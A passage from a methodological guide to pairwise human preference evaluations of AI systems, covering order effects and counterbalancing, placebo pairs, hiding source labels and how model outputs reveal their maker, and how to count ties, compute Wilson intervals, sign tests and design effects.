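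The 20% figure is hard to interpret. A person who answers at random will choose the first position both times in about 25% of pairs and the second position both times in another 25%, so 20% is no higher than guessing would produce and doesn't show an order effect. It doesn't show careful judgment either, because a rater with firm preferences would score close to zero. Koo and colleagues appear to report only the more common of the two directions. If workers chose the first position both times in 20% of pairs and the second both times in another 20%, they were inconsistent but favoured neither position. If the second figure was 5%, they clearly favoured the first. Readers need both numbers to tell these cases apart. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) reports both for model judges, with 15.0% for the first position and 4.2% for the second.

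Professional translators' scores differed very little by position in *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026). The translators marked errors in English-to-Japanese translations and scored each one out of 100, with up to four versions on screen at once in shuffled order. Having to mark errors in every version probably helped, because they couldn't skip one. They also gave scores instead of choosing a winner, and a small position bias that would decide a close comparison might barely change an average score.

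Many more studies could provide this evidence, because any researcher who recorded the positions can count in minutes how often raters chose the output in each one.

### What randomising fixes

Suppose 20% of judgments go to whichever output comes first, whatever its quality, and the rest, made on merit, favour system A over system B 70% of the time. If A always comes first, it wins the first 20% plus 70% of the remaining 80% (56% of all judgments), for a total of 76%. If A always comes second, it wins only 56%. If each system comes first half the time, A wins 66%.

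In general,

observed win rate = (1 − q) · w + q · f

where w is the win rate on merit, q is the share of judgments that go to the first position regardless, and f is the share of pairs in which A comes first. Randomising makes f equal to one half on average. The order effect then no longer helps either system, and A's result no longer depends on where the researchers happened to put it. It also breaks any link between position and quality, which would have let Wang and colleagues rule out the second explanation for their result.

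The loss from 70% to 66% remains. With f at one half, the formula becomes

observed win rate − 50% = (1 − q) · (w − 50%)

so the preference margin, the distance from an even split, shrinks by the share of judgments lost to position. Here it falls from 20 points to 16. More judgments won't bring it back, because each new batch contains the same share of wasted ones. A larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of 66%.

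By the same formula, if 72% of votes go to the top position regardless of which output is there and the remaining 28% split evenly, the top position gets 86%, the share Chi and colleagues observed in Copilot Arena. The table applies both sizes of order effect to a system that wins 70% on merit, in a study with 30 pairs.

| Pairs in which A comes first | Observed win rate if 20% of judgments go to the first position | Observed win rate if 72% do |
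|---|---|---|
| 30 of 30 | 76% | 92% |
| 20 of 30 | 69% | 68% |
| 15 of 30 | 66% | 56% |
| 10 of 30 | 63% | 44% |
| 0 of 30 | 56% | 20% |

Under the stronger order effect, a clearly better system looks only slightly better even when each system is shown first in half of the pairs. If the better system is shown first in only 10 of the 30 pairs, it appears to lose.

This dilution also makes win rates from different studies hard to compare. One team may get 66% and another 60% for the same two systems because the second team's layout encouraged people to stop after the first output. The same problem can arise within a study that compares groups of raters. If position influences one group's choices more, that group's win rates will be closer to 50%, and the group will seem to care less about the difference between the systems.

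### Counterbalancing in small studies

Randomising balances the positions only on average. If a researcher flips a coin for each of 30 pairs, one of the two systems will come first in 20 or more of them about one time in ten. That imbalance moves the result by about three points when 20% of judgments go to the first position (see table). This is small compared with the other uncertainties in a study of 30 pairs, but avoiding it takes no extra effort.

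In counterbalancing, the researcher decides in advance that A will come first in exactly 15 pairs, then draws at random which 15. The random draw matters because a researcher who picks the pairs by hand could put A first on the prompts where it looks best. Alternating the positions is also risky, because a rater who recognises one system's style could notice the pattern and work out which output is which for the rest of the session.

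*Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex* (2026) describes a small study with this kind of design. Five observers compared nine versions of a model that continues video clips, for 36 possible pairings. Each observer saw every pairing four times, with a different clip each time, and the researchers balanced left and right within each pairing. With only 20 judgments per pairing, choosing sides by coin flip could have left one version on the same side far more often than the other in some pairings.

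*CSFlow* (2026), which tests a change to an image generator, instead randomised which version appeared on the left in every trial. It compared only two versions and collected 393 judgments from 49 people. With that many judgments, randomising will put each version on the left between 45% and 55% of the time in about 95 studies out of 100. If 20% of judgments went to one side regardless of which version was there, a 55 to 45 split would change the win rate by only one percentage point, so simple randomising is good enough for this study.

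Researchers who plan to report separate results by type of prompt, baseline or rater should balance which system is shown first within each of those groups, however small. A study with 300 judgments could have an almost even split overall but include only 20 judgments on poems, with one system shown first in 14 of them. An even number of pairs in each group allows an exact split. Singh and colleagues gave each of their six models five pairs of stories, so the most even split possible was three to two.

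When several people judge the same pair, some can see it in one order and the rest in the other. With three raters per pair, as in Chen and colleagues' study of generated interfaces, two would see one order and one would see the other, with the split reversed for the next pair. Having the same rater judge both orders, as Koo and colleagues did, balances the orders exactly. But it doubles each rater's work, and people may remember their earlier answer and repeat it to seem consistent.

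If randomising produces an uneven split, researchers can correct for it in the analysis. They calculate A's win rate separately for pairs where it came first and pairs where it came second, then average the two. In the example, the average of 76% and 56% is 66%, regardless of how many pairs fell into each group. The estimate is slightly noisier than one from a balanced design because the smaller group counts as much as the larger.

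### Reporting order and putting it into a model

Published results should include the win rate for each order, even when the design was balanced. Hunt shows why with invented figures for a cola test. In that example, 73% of people who taste Pepsi first prefer it, as do 41% of those who taste Coke first. A reader who sees only the overall figure of 57% for Pepsi can't tell that most people in each group preferred the cola they tasted first. Balancing the order makes that 57% a fair result, but it is weaker evidence of a settled preference than 57% in both orders would be.

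A study with many systems needs something more compact than two win rates for each pair. In 1977 the statisticians Davidson and Beaver extended the Bradley–Terry model to include the effect of order within a pair. In the basic model, A's chance of beating B is a / (a + b), where a and b are the two strengths. The extended model multiplies the strength of the output in one position by an extra number, k. If that is the first position, then

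chance that A wins when shown first = k·a / (k·a + b)

chance that A wins when shown second = a / (a + k·b)

When k is 1, order makes no difference, and when it is above 1, the output shown first has an advantage. Fitting the model to all the judgments at once gives a strength for every system and one estimate of the order effect.

With the example's win rates of 76% and 56%, the model puts k at about 1.6 and A at twice the strength of B. Without an order effect, A would then win about 67% of the time, compared with the 70% assumed in the example. The results differ because the example assumes that some judgments depend only on position and the rest are unaffected by it, while Davidson and Beaver's model assumes that position slightly influences every judgment. Both accounts fit the two observed win rates perfectly, so the data can't show which is right.

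The disagreement is only three points when the order effect is weak, but it is much larger when the effect is strong. Chi and colleagues ranked their models with a Bradley–Terry model that had no term for order. Because the order was random, this didn't favour any model, but it made the differences between models look smaller. Their reported strengths imply that DeepSeek Coder, ranked top, would win only about 55% of votes against GPT-4o mini, ranked bottom. Adjusting for an 86% lean with Davidson and Beaver's model would raise that to roughly 61%. If most votes ignored quality, as in the worked example, the figure would be roughly 70%. These are rough calculations from published averages, and the models may really have been close.

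Researchers do best to report an adjusted win rate alongside the plain balanced one, not in place of it. It is better still to weaken the order effect before collecting judgments. Researchers can do this by making sure that raters open both outputs and that the two answers are equally easy to give.

### What identical pairs reveal

An identical pair is two copies of the same thing, presented as if they were different. Any preference between them must come from something other than the product. The rater may be choosing by position, guessing, or assuming that a test must contain a difference.

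In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008) gave people pairs of potato chips, orange juices and chocolate chip cookies. Some pairs contained different products, and others, called placebo pairs, contained identical samples. Most people reported a preference between the identical samples, even though they could answer "no preference". They reported slightly fewer false preferences when they instead rated how much they liked each sample. A six-point scale produced the fewest, which the researchers attributed to its small number of categories. With fewer categories, two slightly different impressions are more likely to get the same rating.

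Kim and colleagues' result suggests that people might name a winner more than half the time even when there is no difference to see. If 80% of judgments in an AI study name a winner and the rest are ties, raters may have seen a difference in fewer than 80% of pairs. A low share of ties is therefore poor evidence that two systems differ, and the way the decisive judgments split between the systems is far more informative.

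Ennis and Ennis proposed in 2012 that each type of food product should have a benchmark called an "identicality norm", the share of people who state a preference between identical samples of it. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014) explain in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* that comparing a test of different products with this norm can reveal groups of consumers with opposite tastes. Suppose that with identical cookies, 30% of people choose each sample and 40% have no preference. With two different recipes, 45% choose each and 10% have no preference. Both splits are even, but 90% of people state a preference between the recipes, compared with 60% for the identical cookies, so some people probably like one recipe and others the other.

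The comparison works only if the norm is accurate. Christensen and colleagues showed that the test Ennis and Ennis had suggested gives too many false positives unless the norm comes from a very large sample, because the test treats the norm as exactly known. They identified two alternatives that work with samples of the usual size. The norm also depends on the type of product, so one measured for cookies can't be applied to chatbot answers.

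Identical pairs seem to be rare in studies of AI outputs. Copilot Arena users never saw one, because Chi and colleagues displayed the code only once when both models wrote the same thing. This makes sense in a working tool, but showing both copies would have been an easy way to measure how much users favour the top position. The closest equivalent is in the translation study, where Zouhar and colleagues included duplicate translations to see whether the same person would score them alike. The two scores differed by 5 to 14 points out of 100 on average, depending on the setup. If scores like these were turned into preferences, one copy of a text would often beat the other.

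Exact copies work less well with AI-generated text than with cookies, because anyone who reads two short texts side by side will notice that they are word for word the same, and may start looking for other tricks. A copy then mainly tests whether the rater is reading. Copies should work better with music, where people hear one clip after the other. For text, researchers can instead pair two outputs that the same system produced for the same prompt. One may be better than the other, so a preference between them isn't false. But if the researchers assign the positions at random, neither position has an advantage in quality, and a consistent preference for one position is an order effect.

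A few identical pairs give only a rough measurement. Suppose six raters each judge five pairs of identical music clips, and 21 of the 30 judgments name a winner. The true rate of false preferences could be anywhere from about half to about four fifths. If 15 of those 21 judgments favour the first clip, this suggests an order effect, but a split at least that uneven in either direction would happen by chance about one time in 13. The study's real pairs provide much more data on order, since they also have a first and a second clip. But they can't show how often raters would name a winner when there is no difference, so even 30 judgments on identical pairs are useful.

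## What does hiding the source achieve, and when does it fail?

Hiding the source keeps raters from favouring an output because of the system's name. Randomising can't prevent this, because the name stays attached to the system's outputs. If raters can see the names, any preference for one of them affects the win rate, however many judgments the researchers collect.

Researchers measure how source labels affect people's preferences by showing the same outputs to some people with labels and to others without. The experiments below compare human writing with AI writing, so their results apply only loosely to comparisons between two AI systems.

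### What labels do to the votes

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) ran an experiment of this kind with 556 people. They took 30 passages from the English translation of *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote another version of each passage from a plain account of the story and a short instruction, such as to turn it into science fiction. Each participant saw five pairs and chose the passage in each that better matched the named style. As in the VIVALDI study, participants judged one named quality rather than giving an overall preference.

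Haverals and Martin randomly divided the participants into three groups. One group saw the texts labelled only A and B, with no mention of AI in the task. Another saw the true labels, which attributed one text to Queneau and his translator and the other to GPT-4. The third saw those labels swapped. Haverals and Martin also gave the task to 13 AI models.

| Labels | People who chose GPT-4's passage | AI models that chose it |
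|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |

GPT-4 did 7.5 points worse than in the blind test when people were told the truth, and 6.2 points better when its work was credited to Queneau. The blind result is nearly halfway between the other two, as it would be if a human label added about seven points to whichever passage carried it. Haverals and Martin define the bias as the full 13.7-point gap between the two labelled groups. For researchers deciding whether to hide names, the gap of about seven points between blind and labelled results is more relevant. Here, correct labels turned a modest win for GPT-4 into a result that chance could explain.

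One of the labels named Queneau, a celebrated author, so his fame may have contributed to the bias. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the experiment with two other pairs of labels. One pair was "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human", and the other was "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". The bias was about as large with both pairs. But only AI models took part in these replications, so the results can't show how much of the effect on people came from Queneau's fame. The models were also much more sensitive to labels than people were, so researchers who use a model as a judge have at least as much reason to remove names as those who use people.

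People who saw labels decided in about 90 seconds, compared with 116 for the blind group. They may have used the label as a shortcut, much as Hunt expected shoppers to use a brand name when choosing gum. People seem to rely on the label less when a passage has to follow a firm rule. One of Queneau's exercises bans the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt used it nine times. With true labels, 12 of 31 people chose GPT-4's passage, but when the label credited it to Queneau, only 6 of 33 did. The groups are too small to show that the false label put people off, but it clearly didn't make them more likely to choose the passage.

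Other kinds of writing show a similar pattern. In a field experiment reported in *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content*, Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025) used answers to popular questions, some written by people and some by AI, and told half the participants the source of each answer. Participants preferred the AI answers overall, but this preference was significantly weaker among those who knew the source.

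Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University tested short stories in *Bot or Not* (2026). According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. The researchers told every reader who had written the story, sometimes falsely. Readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). They also rated stories higher when they believed a person had written them, whoever the real author was. ChatGPT's stories got the highest ratings when they were falsely credited to a person, as Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов*. Because every reader saw a label, the experiment measures the difference between the two labels and can't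 show how the stories would have done without one.

### Why labels sometimes seem to make no difference

Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable effect of the named author on readers' ratings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two stories of about 200 words each, and each of 254 readers read one, labelled with a human writer's name, Claude's name or no name. On a seven-point scale, the average ratings were 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with none. Chance could easily produce differences of this size.

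This result is compatible with the others. The gap between the human and AI labels was 0.20 points, with a margin of error of about ±0.44, so the true penalty could be more than half a point or zero. An effect as large as the one in the Queneau experiment, relative to the spread of the marks, would be roughly 0.4 points, which is within that range. Todasco and Cesare note that their study could detect only medium-sized or larger effects. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) reports consistently lower marks for creative writing that readers believed an AI had written or helped to write. Its sixteen experiments had 27,491 participants, according to PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, or about 1,700 each. That series deserves more weight on whether a penalty exists.

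The designs also differ in how hard the label is to ignore. Participants in the Queneau experiment saw two contrasting labels together, five times. Todasco and Cesare's readers saw one label once, and the researchers excluded 43 of the 300 people recruited because they couldn't correctly say afterwards whose name had been on the story. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, likewise found that 101 participants were poor at remembering which content came from AI and which from people. A pairwise study with visible names would be much more like the Queneau experiment, so its raters would probably notice the names.

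An average can also hide differences in how readers respond to a named source. In *Know Your Author*, readers who disliked AI were less willing to recommend the story if it carried Claude's name, while AI enthusiasts showed little or no such reluctance. If fans of two rival AI companies saw the names, their opposite biases could cancel out in the average.

The size of the effect also depends on what researchers measure. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people a short story labelled as written by a human or by AI. People rated the story lower under the AI label but were willing to spend just as much time and money on finishing it (Johnson, 2025, *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works*). The label changed their stated opinions, which are what preference studies collect.

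Customers usually know whose product they are using, so a company that wants to predict what they will choose may want a labelled comparison, which shows raters the names. The result will reflect both the quality of the outputs and the reputation of their makers, so a blind win rate is better evidence for a claim about the outputs alone.

### How outputs give away their source

Removing a name doesn't stop people from forming a belief about the source. Todasco and Cesare asked their readers how long the author had spent on the story. The typical estimate was 148 minutes under the human name, 6 minutes under Claude's and 75 minutes with no name. Many readers who saw no name apparently assumed that a person wrote it.

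Raters may also recognise a system from its style. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected answers from five 2024 chatbots to the same requests and trained a classifier to name the chatbot behind each answer. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. ChatGPT often opened with "certainly", and Claude with "according to the text". When the researchers replaced every word with a placeholder and left only the formatting (headings, bullet points, bold type), a classifier was still right 73.1% of the time.

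Such programs learn from thousands of examples, but newer models can identify the source without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave AI models a single story, news article or opinion piece and asked which model had written it. The three best, two from Anthropic and one from Google, named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models. In their explanations, they cited small habits, such as GPT models' tendency to leave out the comma before the last item in a list, Claude's spaces around dashes, and Gemini's mix of curly and straight quotation marks. A paid rater can now paste both outputs into a chatbot and ask where they came from.

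The risk is much smaller for some comparisons. For the other eight companies in the test, the best model named the right company only 35% of the time. All three strong models attributed nearly everything written by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. They also rarely identified a model's exact version, and the best did so for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. Sun and colleagues' classifiers did only slightly better than chance when the same model had written both texts under different sampling settings, such as temperature. Blinding is therefore likely to work better when a company compares two versions of its own model than when it compares its model with a rival's.

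A classifier with enough examples can still pick up small differences between models' answers. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) found detectable differences even between lightly adapted versions of one base model. But a person reading two answers may not notice the differences a classifier can detect.

Ordinary readers do poorly even at the seemingly easier task of telling AI writing from human writing. In two further experiments by Sears and Weisberg, readers were right 51.97% of the time (481 people) and 39.93% of the time (424 people). In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgments of news texts and couldn't reliably tell the two apart either. *Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering* (2025) reports that neither expertise in AI nor frequent use of it made people significantly better at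 spotting AI-written software requirements.

This is only partly reassuring, because an average near 50% can hide a few raters who recognise a style almost every time. The 39.93% figure is below chance, which suggests that readers noticed a difference between the stories but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Wrong beliefs about the source can affect votes as much as correct ones, as happened with the reversed labels in the Queneau experiment. These tests also provide little evidence about whether a rater who uses one chatbot every day can tell it from another.

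Clues other than style can also reveal the source. In a live chat, one system may reply in two seconds and the other in ten. A chatbot may name itself or its maker, and a visitor to an open voting site can ask it to. A refusal may contain a company's stock wording, and an image may carry a watermark or a familiar flaw in the hands. Researchers who store all the outputs before the study begins can remove differences in speed and search the texts for company names, but they have to look for the remaining clues by eye.

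### Removing clues without removing quality

Making the outputs look alike hides their source less than one might expect. When Sun and colleagues told four smaller models to write in plain text, without lists or bold type, their classifier's accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%. A limit of one paragraph and 100 words left it at 93.0%. They also had another AI model paraphrase the five chatbots' answers or translate them into Chinese, and the classifier was still right more than 90% of the time. Only summarising lowered accuracy substantially, to 58.1%, but raters who read a summary are no longer judging the original output.

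People probably rely more than classifiers do on visible features such as headings, so plain text may hide the source from them better than these figures suggest. But formatting can be part of what makes an answer good. A recipe with numbered steps is easier to follow than the same words in one block, so removing the numbers puts the system that used them well at a disadvantage. Asking every system to write in plain text avoids damaging finished answers, but it changes the request, so the results apply only to plain-text answers. Paraphrasing the answers is worse, because raters then partly judge the model that did the rewriting.

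A sensible rule is to change only features that no user would count as part of a response's quality. Researchers can use the same quotation marks and dashes throughout and delete sentences in which a chatbot introduces itself. Haverals and Martin removed lead-ins such as "Here is the rewritten version:" from GPT-4's passages and made no other changes. If it's unclear whether formatting counts as quality, half the raters can see the original layout and half a plain version. If a system wins 65% of the time with its formatting and 55% without, the formatting accounts for ten percentage points, but the result doesn't show whether raters found it useful or used it to recognise the system.

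### Asking raters to guess the source

Researchers can check the blinding by asking raters which system they think made each output. They should ask after the last judgment, because asking earlier would encourage raters to look for clues. If the guesses are right about half the time, there is no sign that raters recognised the systems. If they are right much more often, researchers can compare the win rates among raters who guessed correctly and those who didn't.

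That comparison is easy to misread, because raters may base their guesses on their preferences. Suppose raters prefer system A 60% of the time but can't recognise either system's output. They have all heard that A is stronger, so they guess that the output they preferred came from A. Their guesses will be right 60% of the time, and A will win every vote that came with a right guess and lose every vote that came with a wrong one. Blinding would seem to have failed completely, even though no rater recognised either system. If only half the raters guess this way and the rest guess at random, A still wins 82% of the votes with a right guess and 33% of those with a wrong one. For the same reason, researchers shouldn't discard the votes of people who guessed correctly, because most of those votes would be for A.

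A test among fans of the fantasy writer Mark Lawrence may show the same habit. 964 people rated eight unlabelled stories and guessed which were by AI. They got an average of three right, and three of the four highest-rated stories were AI-generated (AI Central's *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*). The human stories were by Lawrence and other established novelists, including Robin Hobb (PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*). This is what one would expect if readers assumed that the stories they liked were by people. A single reader's score on a test this short means little, since about 15% of people would get six or more right by luck.

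Asking raters to explain their guesses can help show whether they recognised a style, such as spaces around dashes, or based the guess on which answer they preferred. Researchers can also recruit a separate group, show them labelled examples from both systems, and test how well they identify the source of new outputs. This group's guesses can't affect the votes in the main study. Its members can still use quality as a clue, so the test works best on pairs of about equal quality.

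A leak matters most when the win rate is close to 50%. In the Queneau experiment, showing the true labels to everyone in a group moved the result by 7.5 points. If one in five raters recognised the systems and reacted as strongly, the win rate would move by roughly 1.5 points. That could change which system wins in a study that ends at 51%, but it would hardly matter at 70%. Raters might react more strongly to well-known rival companies, but these experiments did not measure that.

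### Hiding the source from staff and analysts

The research team can influence the result as well as the raters. Someone has to decide whether a strange-looking image is a broken file, whether to generate it again and how to answer a rater who asks what the question means. If that person knows which system made the image and hopes a particular system will win, each of these decisions can be biased. A program can assemble the pairs from coded file names, so that the staff who check files and deal with raters never need to know which system made which image. Hiding the source from staff matters most when a researcher sits in the room with the raters, because even a facial expression can give them a hint.

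The analyst decides which raters to exclude and how to interpret unclear comments, so the systems should be labeled X and Y in the data until those decisions are final. But if X has won 70% of the votes and everyone on the team expects their own system to win, the analyst will easily guess which system X is. A safer method is to write the analysis code and test it on a copy of the data in which a program has randomly reassigned the winners. The analyst can then check that the code works without learning which system is ahead.

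A study can hide the source from raters, staff and analysts in any combination. The term "double-blind" doesn't make clear which of them knew the source, so a paper should specify who did.

### Why authors make poor raters

Researchers who built a system are poor judges of it even when the names are hidden, because they have usually spent months looking at its outputs. They know its common phrases and typical mistakes, and may have seen the very outputs in the test. Desai and colleagues found that AI models were far better at naming the human author of a text when they were familiar with that author. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the writer of 92% of stories by authors it had said it knew well, but of fewer than 2% of texts by people it had said it didn't know at all. This result is about AI models, and general experience with AI didn't help people in the software requirements study. But researchers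 judging their own system have long exposure to one of the two systems being compared, which is more specific than general experience with AI.

Authors also know what their method is supposed to improve. LiveSVG had to give workers a tip to favour complex motion, but an author who had spent a year making drawings move would look for it without being told. That author's judgment can be honest and still differ from that of a user who cares more about whether the drawing looks right. When a pair is close, an author also has a personal reason to favour their own method.

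Authors are well suited to testing the instructions and finding broken files before the study starts, but even a small team can usually find colleagues who have never seen the system's outputs to do the voting. If authors have to vote, they can first check whether they recognise each system's outputs by sorting a separate unlabelled batch by system. An author who sorts 18 out of 20 correctly isn't effectively blinded, and the paper should report that author's votes separately from the main result.

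## How is a win rate calculated, and how uncertain is it?

Suppose raters compare system A with a baseline on 60 prompts, giving one judgment on each. A wins 36 times, loses 14 times and ties 10 times. The researchers could report A's win rate as 60% if they count only outright wins, 68.3% if they count each tie as half a win, or 72% if they exclude ties. They could also subtract the baseline's share of wins from A's, with ties included in the total, and report a lead of 36.7 percentage points.

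### Four ways to count the same judgments

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Result if wins and losses were equal, with ten ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties dropped | 36 / (36 + 14) | 72% | 50% |
| Ties counted as half | (36 + 5) / 60 | 68.3% | 50% |
| Outright wins over all comparisons | 36 / 60 | 60% | 41.7% |
| Wins minus losses | (36 − 14) / 60 | 36.7 points | 0 points |

In the VIVALDI study, Rakshit and colleagues dropped the ties. In the example, this gives 72%, the share of decisive judgments that went to A. This figure suits a reader who wants to know which output people favor when they have a preference, but it doesn't show how often they have one, since three wins, one loss and 56 ties would give 75%.

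Cohere counts each tie as half a win for each side. The resulting 68.3% is how often A would win if raters settled every tie by flipping a coin. Ties stay in the total, so having many of them moves the win rate closer to 50%.

In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) calculated a "strict" win rate, which divides outright wins by all comparisons, including ties. Their raters, law students and graduate researchers in AI and law, chose the more realistic of two questions that a US Supreme Court justice might ask a lawyer. A strict rate suits a buyer who will switch to a new system only if people actively prefer it. But because ties count in the denominator, a system can win more often than it loses and still score below 50%, so readers can easily mistake it for the loser.

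In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), physicians compared answers to real medical questions. On accuracy, OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool, won 45.0% of its comparisons with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 won 14.7%, and the rest were ties. A reader who saw only the 45.0% could think OpenEvidence had lost. Dropping the ties would give OpenEvidence a win rate of about 75%, and counting each tie as half a win would give about 65%.

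Feng and colleagues chose wins minus losses as their main measure, and by it OpenEvidence is 30.3 points ahead in that pairing. This measure contains the same information as a win rate that counts each tie as half a win. Halving it and adding 50 gives that win rate, so 36.7 points becomes 68.3%. Zero plainly means an even contest, but a reader may mistake "36.7" for a win rate.

The choice of rule for ties matters most when two systems are close. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models, rising to 21.1% among pairs whose decisive judgments split almost evenly. Ties are evidence that two systems are similar, so dropping them discards more of this evidence when the systems are close. For example, a system with 30 wins, 20 losses and 50 ties has a win rate of 60% if ties are dropped and 55% if each tie counts as half a win.

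### Why readers need the raw counts

A reader can calculate all four measures from the numbers of wins, losses and ties, but often not from a percentage alone. Rakshit and colleagues' highest win rate, 72.4%, comes from at most 60 pairs, so it must be either 21 wins out of 29 or 42 out of 58. The instructions discouraged ties, so 42 out of 58 is more likely, but 21 out of 29 would be much weaker evidence.

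A count of ties can also combine different kinds of answer. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as a tie when raters took opposite sides. Of the 34 ties for questions written by Meta's Llama 3.3, 15 were disagreements of this kind, so the total alone could wrongly suggest that raters found the questions equally realistic in all 34 cases.

Their raters could also mark both questions as bad, which gave neither side any credit. One version of Gemini 2.5 Pro won 62 comparisons, lost 41, tied 26 and had 23 marked as bad. With each tie counted as half a win, its win rate was 49.3%, below 50% even though it won more often than it lost. GPT-4o, with 62 wins, 46 losses, 31 ties and 13 bad pairs, ranked above it at 51.0%. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), which analyses votes from an open voting site, treats "both bad" as a tie. Under that rule, Gemini would rank above GPT-4o, with 56.9% to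 55.3%.

When both answers are bad, a study can reasonably count the pair as a tie, because it doesn't show which system is better, or give neither system credit, because a user gains nothing from a bad answer. It is safest to report these pairs separately.

Zhang and colleagues call a win rate "strict" when it gives no credit for ties, while Feng and colleagues use the term for a rate that counts a win only when the physician strongly preferred the answer.

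### The interval around a win rate

A different 50 decisive judgments would probably not have split 36 to 14 again. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the win rate that the researchers would find with unlimited judgments of the same kind. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval, which is

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

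where p is the win rate, n is the number of judgments and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 36 wins in 50, p is 0.72. The centre of the interval comes out at 70.4% and the distance to each end at 12.1 points, so the interval runs from about 58% to 83%. "95%" describes the method: if researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

The simpler textbook interval, p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 60% to 84% here, which is close enough to the Wilson interval. But it is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If A won 20 out of 20, the simple formula would put the true win rate at exactly 100%, with no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval would run from 84% to 100%.

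Half-ties need a different formula, because each judgment can now be worth 0, ½ or 1. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) uses the ordinary variance of these scores, which is

share of wins + (share of ties)/4 − p²

In the example, the variance is 0.600 + 0.042 − 0.467, or about 0.175. Dividing by 60 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 5.4 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the win rate, from about 58% to 79%. This normal approximation works well with the thousand or so comparisons in that paper, but less well with a few dozen or when one system wins nearly every comparison.

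Intervals also show that some published win rates are too close to 50% to establish which model people prefer. For example, Cohere's Command A had a win rate of 51.4% against GPT-4o on 150 reasoning prompts, counting each tie as half a win. With one judgment per prompt, the margin of error could be as large as eight points either way, much more than the 1.4 points separating the result from 50%.

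### The test against 50%

The sign test checks whether a split is more uneven than chance would easily produce. It drops the ties and treats each decisive judgment as the toss of a fair coin. In 50 tosses, the chance of 36 or more heads is

(C(50,36) + C(50,37) + … + C(50,50)) / 2⁵⁰ = 0.0013

where C(50,36) is the number of ways to choose 36 tosses out of 50. A split this uneven in the baseline's favour would be equally surprising, so a two-sided test doubles the figure to 0.0026, or about one in 380. This is the p-value.

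Testing a strict win rate against 50% can mislead because it treats ties as losses. If A wins 36 of 60 comparisons and ties ten, this test gives a p-value of about 0.16. The null hypothesis, the assumption under test, should be that A wins as often as it loses.

The p-value of 0.0026 means that if raters had no overall preference, a split at least as uneven as 36 to 14 would happen by chance about once in 380 studies. It is not the probability that the systems are equally good, which also depends on how plausible a difference was before the study. For example, a tiny change to a model's settings is less likely to make a difference than a new generation of the model.

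A p-value does not measure the size of a difference. A system that wins 5,200 of 10,000 judgments has a p-value of about 0.00006 but a barely noticeable advantage. One that wins 7 of 10 has a p-value of 0.34, which is not evidence that the two systems are equal. It may be far better, but ten judgments are too few to tell (a later section explains how many are enough). The confidence interval is more useful in both cases because it shows which differences are still plausible.

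### Why 180 judgments can be worth only 100

The interval and the test both assume that the judgments are independent. In the example, that assumption is reasonable if 60 people judged one prompt each. It is usually wrong when several people judge the same pair, because the later judgments partly repeat the first.

The within-prompt correlation, ρ, measures how strongly judgments on the same prompt go together. It is 0 if two raters who see the same pair agree no more often than two who see different pairs, and 1 if raters of the same pair always agree. With m raters per prompt, the design effect is

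1 + (m − 1)ρ

and dividing the number of judgments by it gives the effective number. For 60 prompts with three raters each and a correlation of 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8. The 180 judgments carry as much information as 100 independent ones.

If A wins 60% of those 180 judgments, the Wilson interval is 53% to 67% when all 180 are treated as independent. Counted as 100 independent judgments, they give an interval of 50% to 69%, which makes the preference for A borderline. With these 60 prompts and a correlation of 0.4, even an unlimited number of raters would provide no more information than 150 independent judgments.

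The same problem arises when one rater judges many prompts, because a rater who likes A's style tends to favor A throughout. Suppose six raters each judge 30 prompts, with no prompt repeated, and judgments by the same rater have a correlation of only 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45, so the 180 judgments provide about as much information as 73 independent ones. The design effect is larger than in the example above, despite the weaker correlation, because each rater contributes so many judgments.

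Raters can differ a lot even within one study. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which collected experts' aesthetic preferences, one rater never declared a tie, while another declared one in 25.7% of comparisons. Raters' individual rates of choosing option A ranged from 52.8% to 70.0%.

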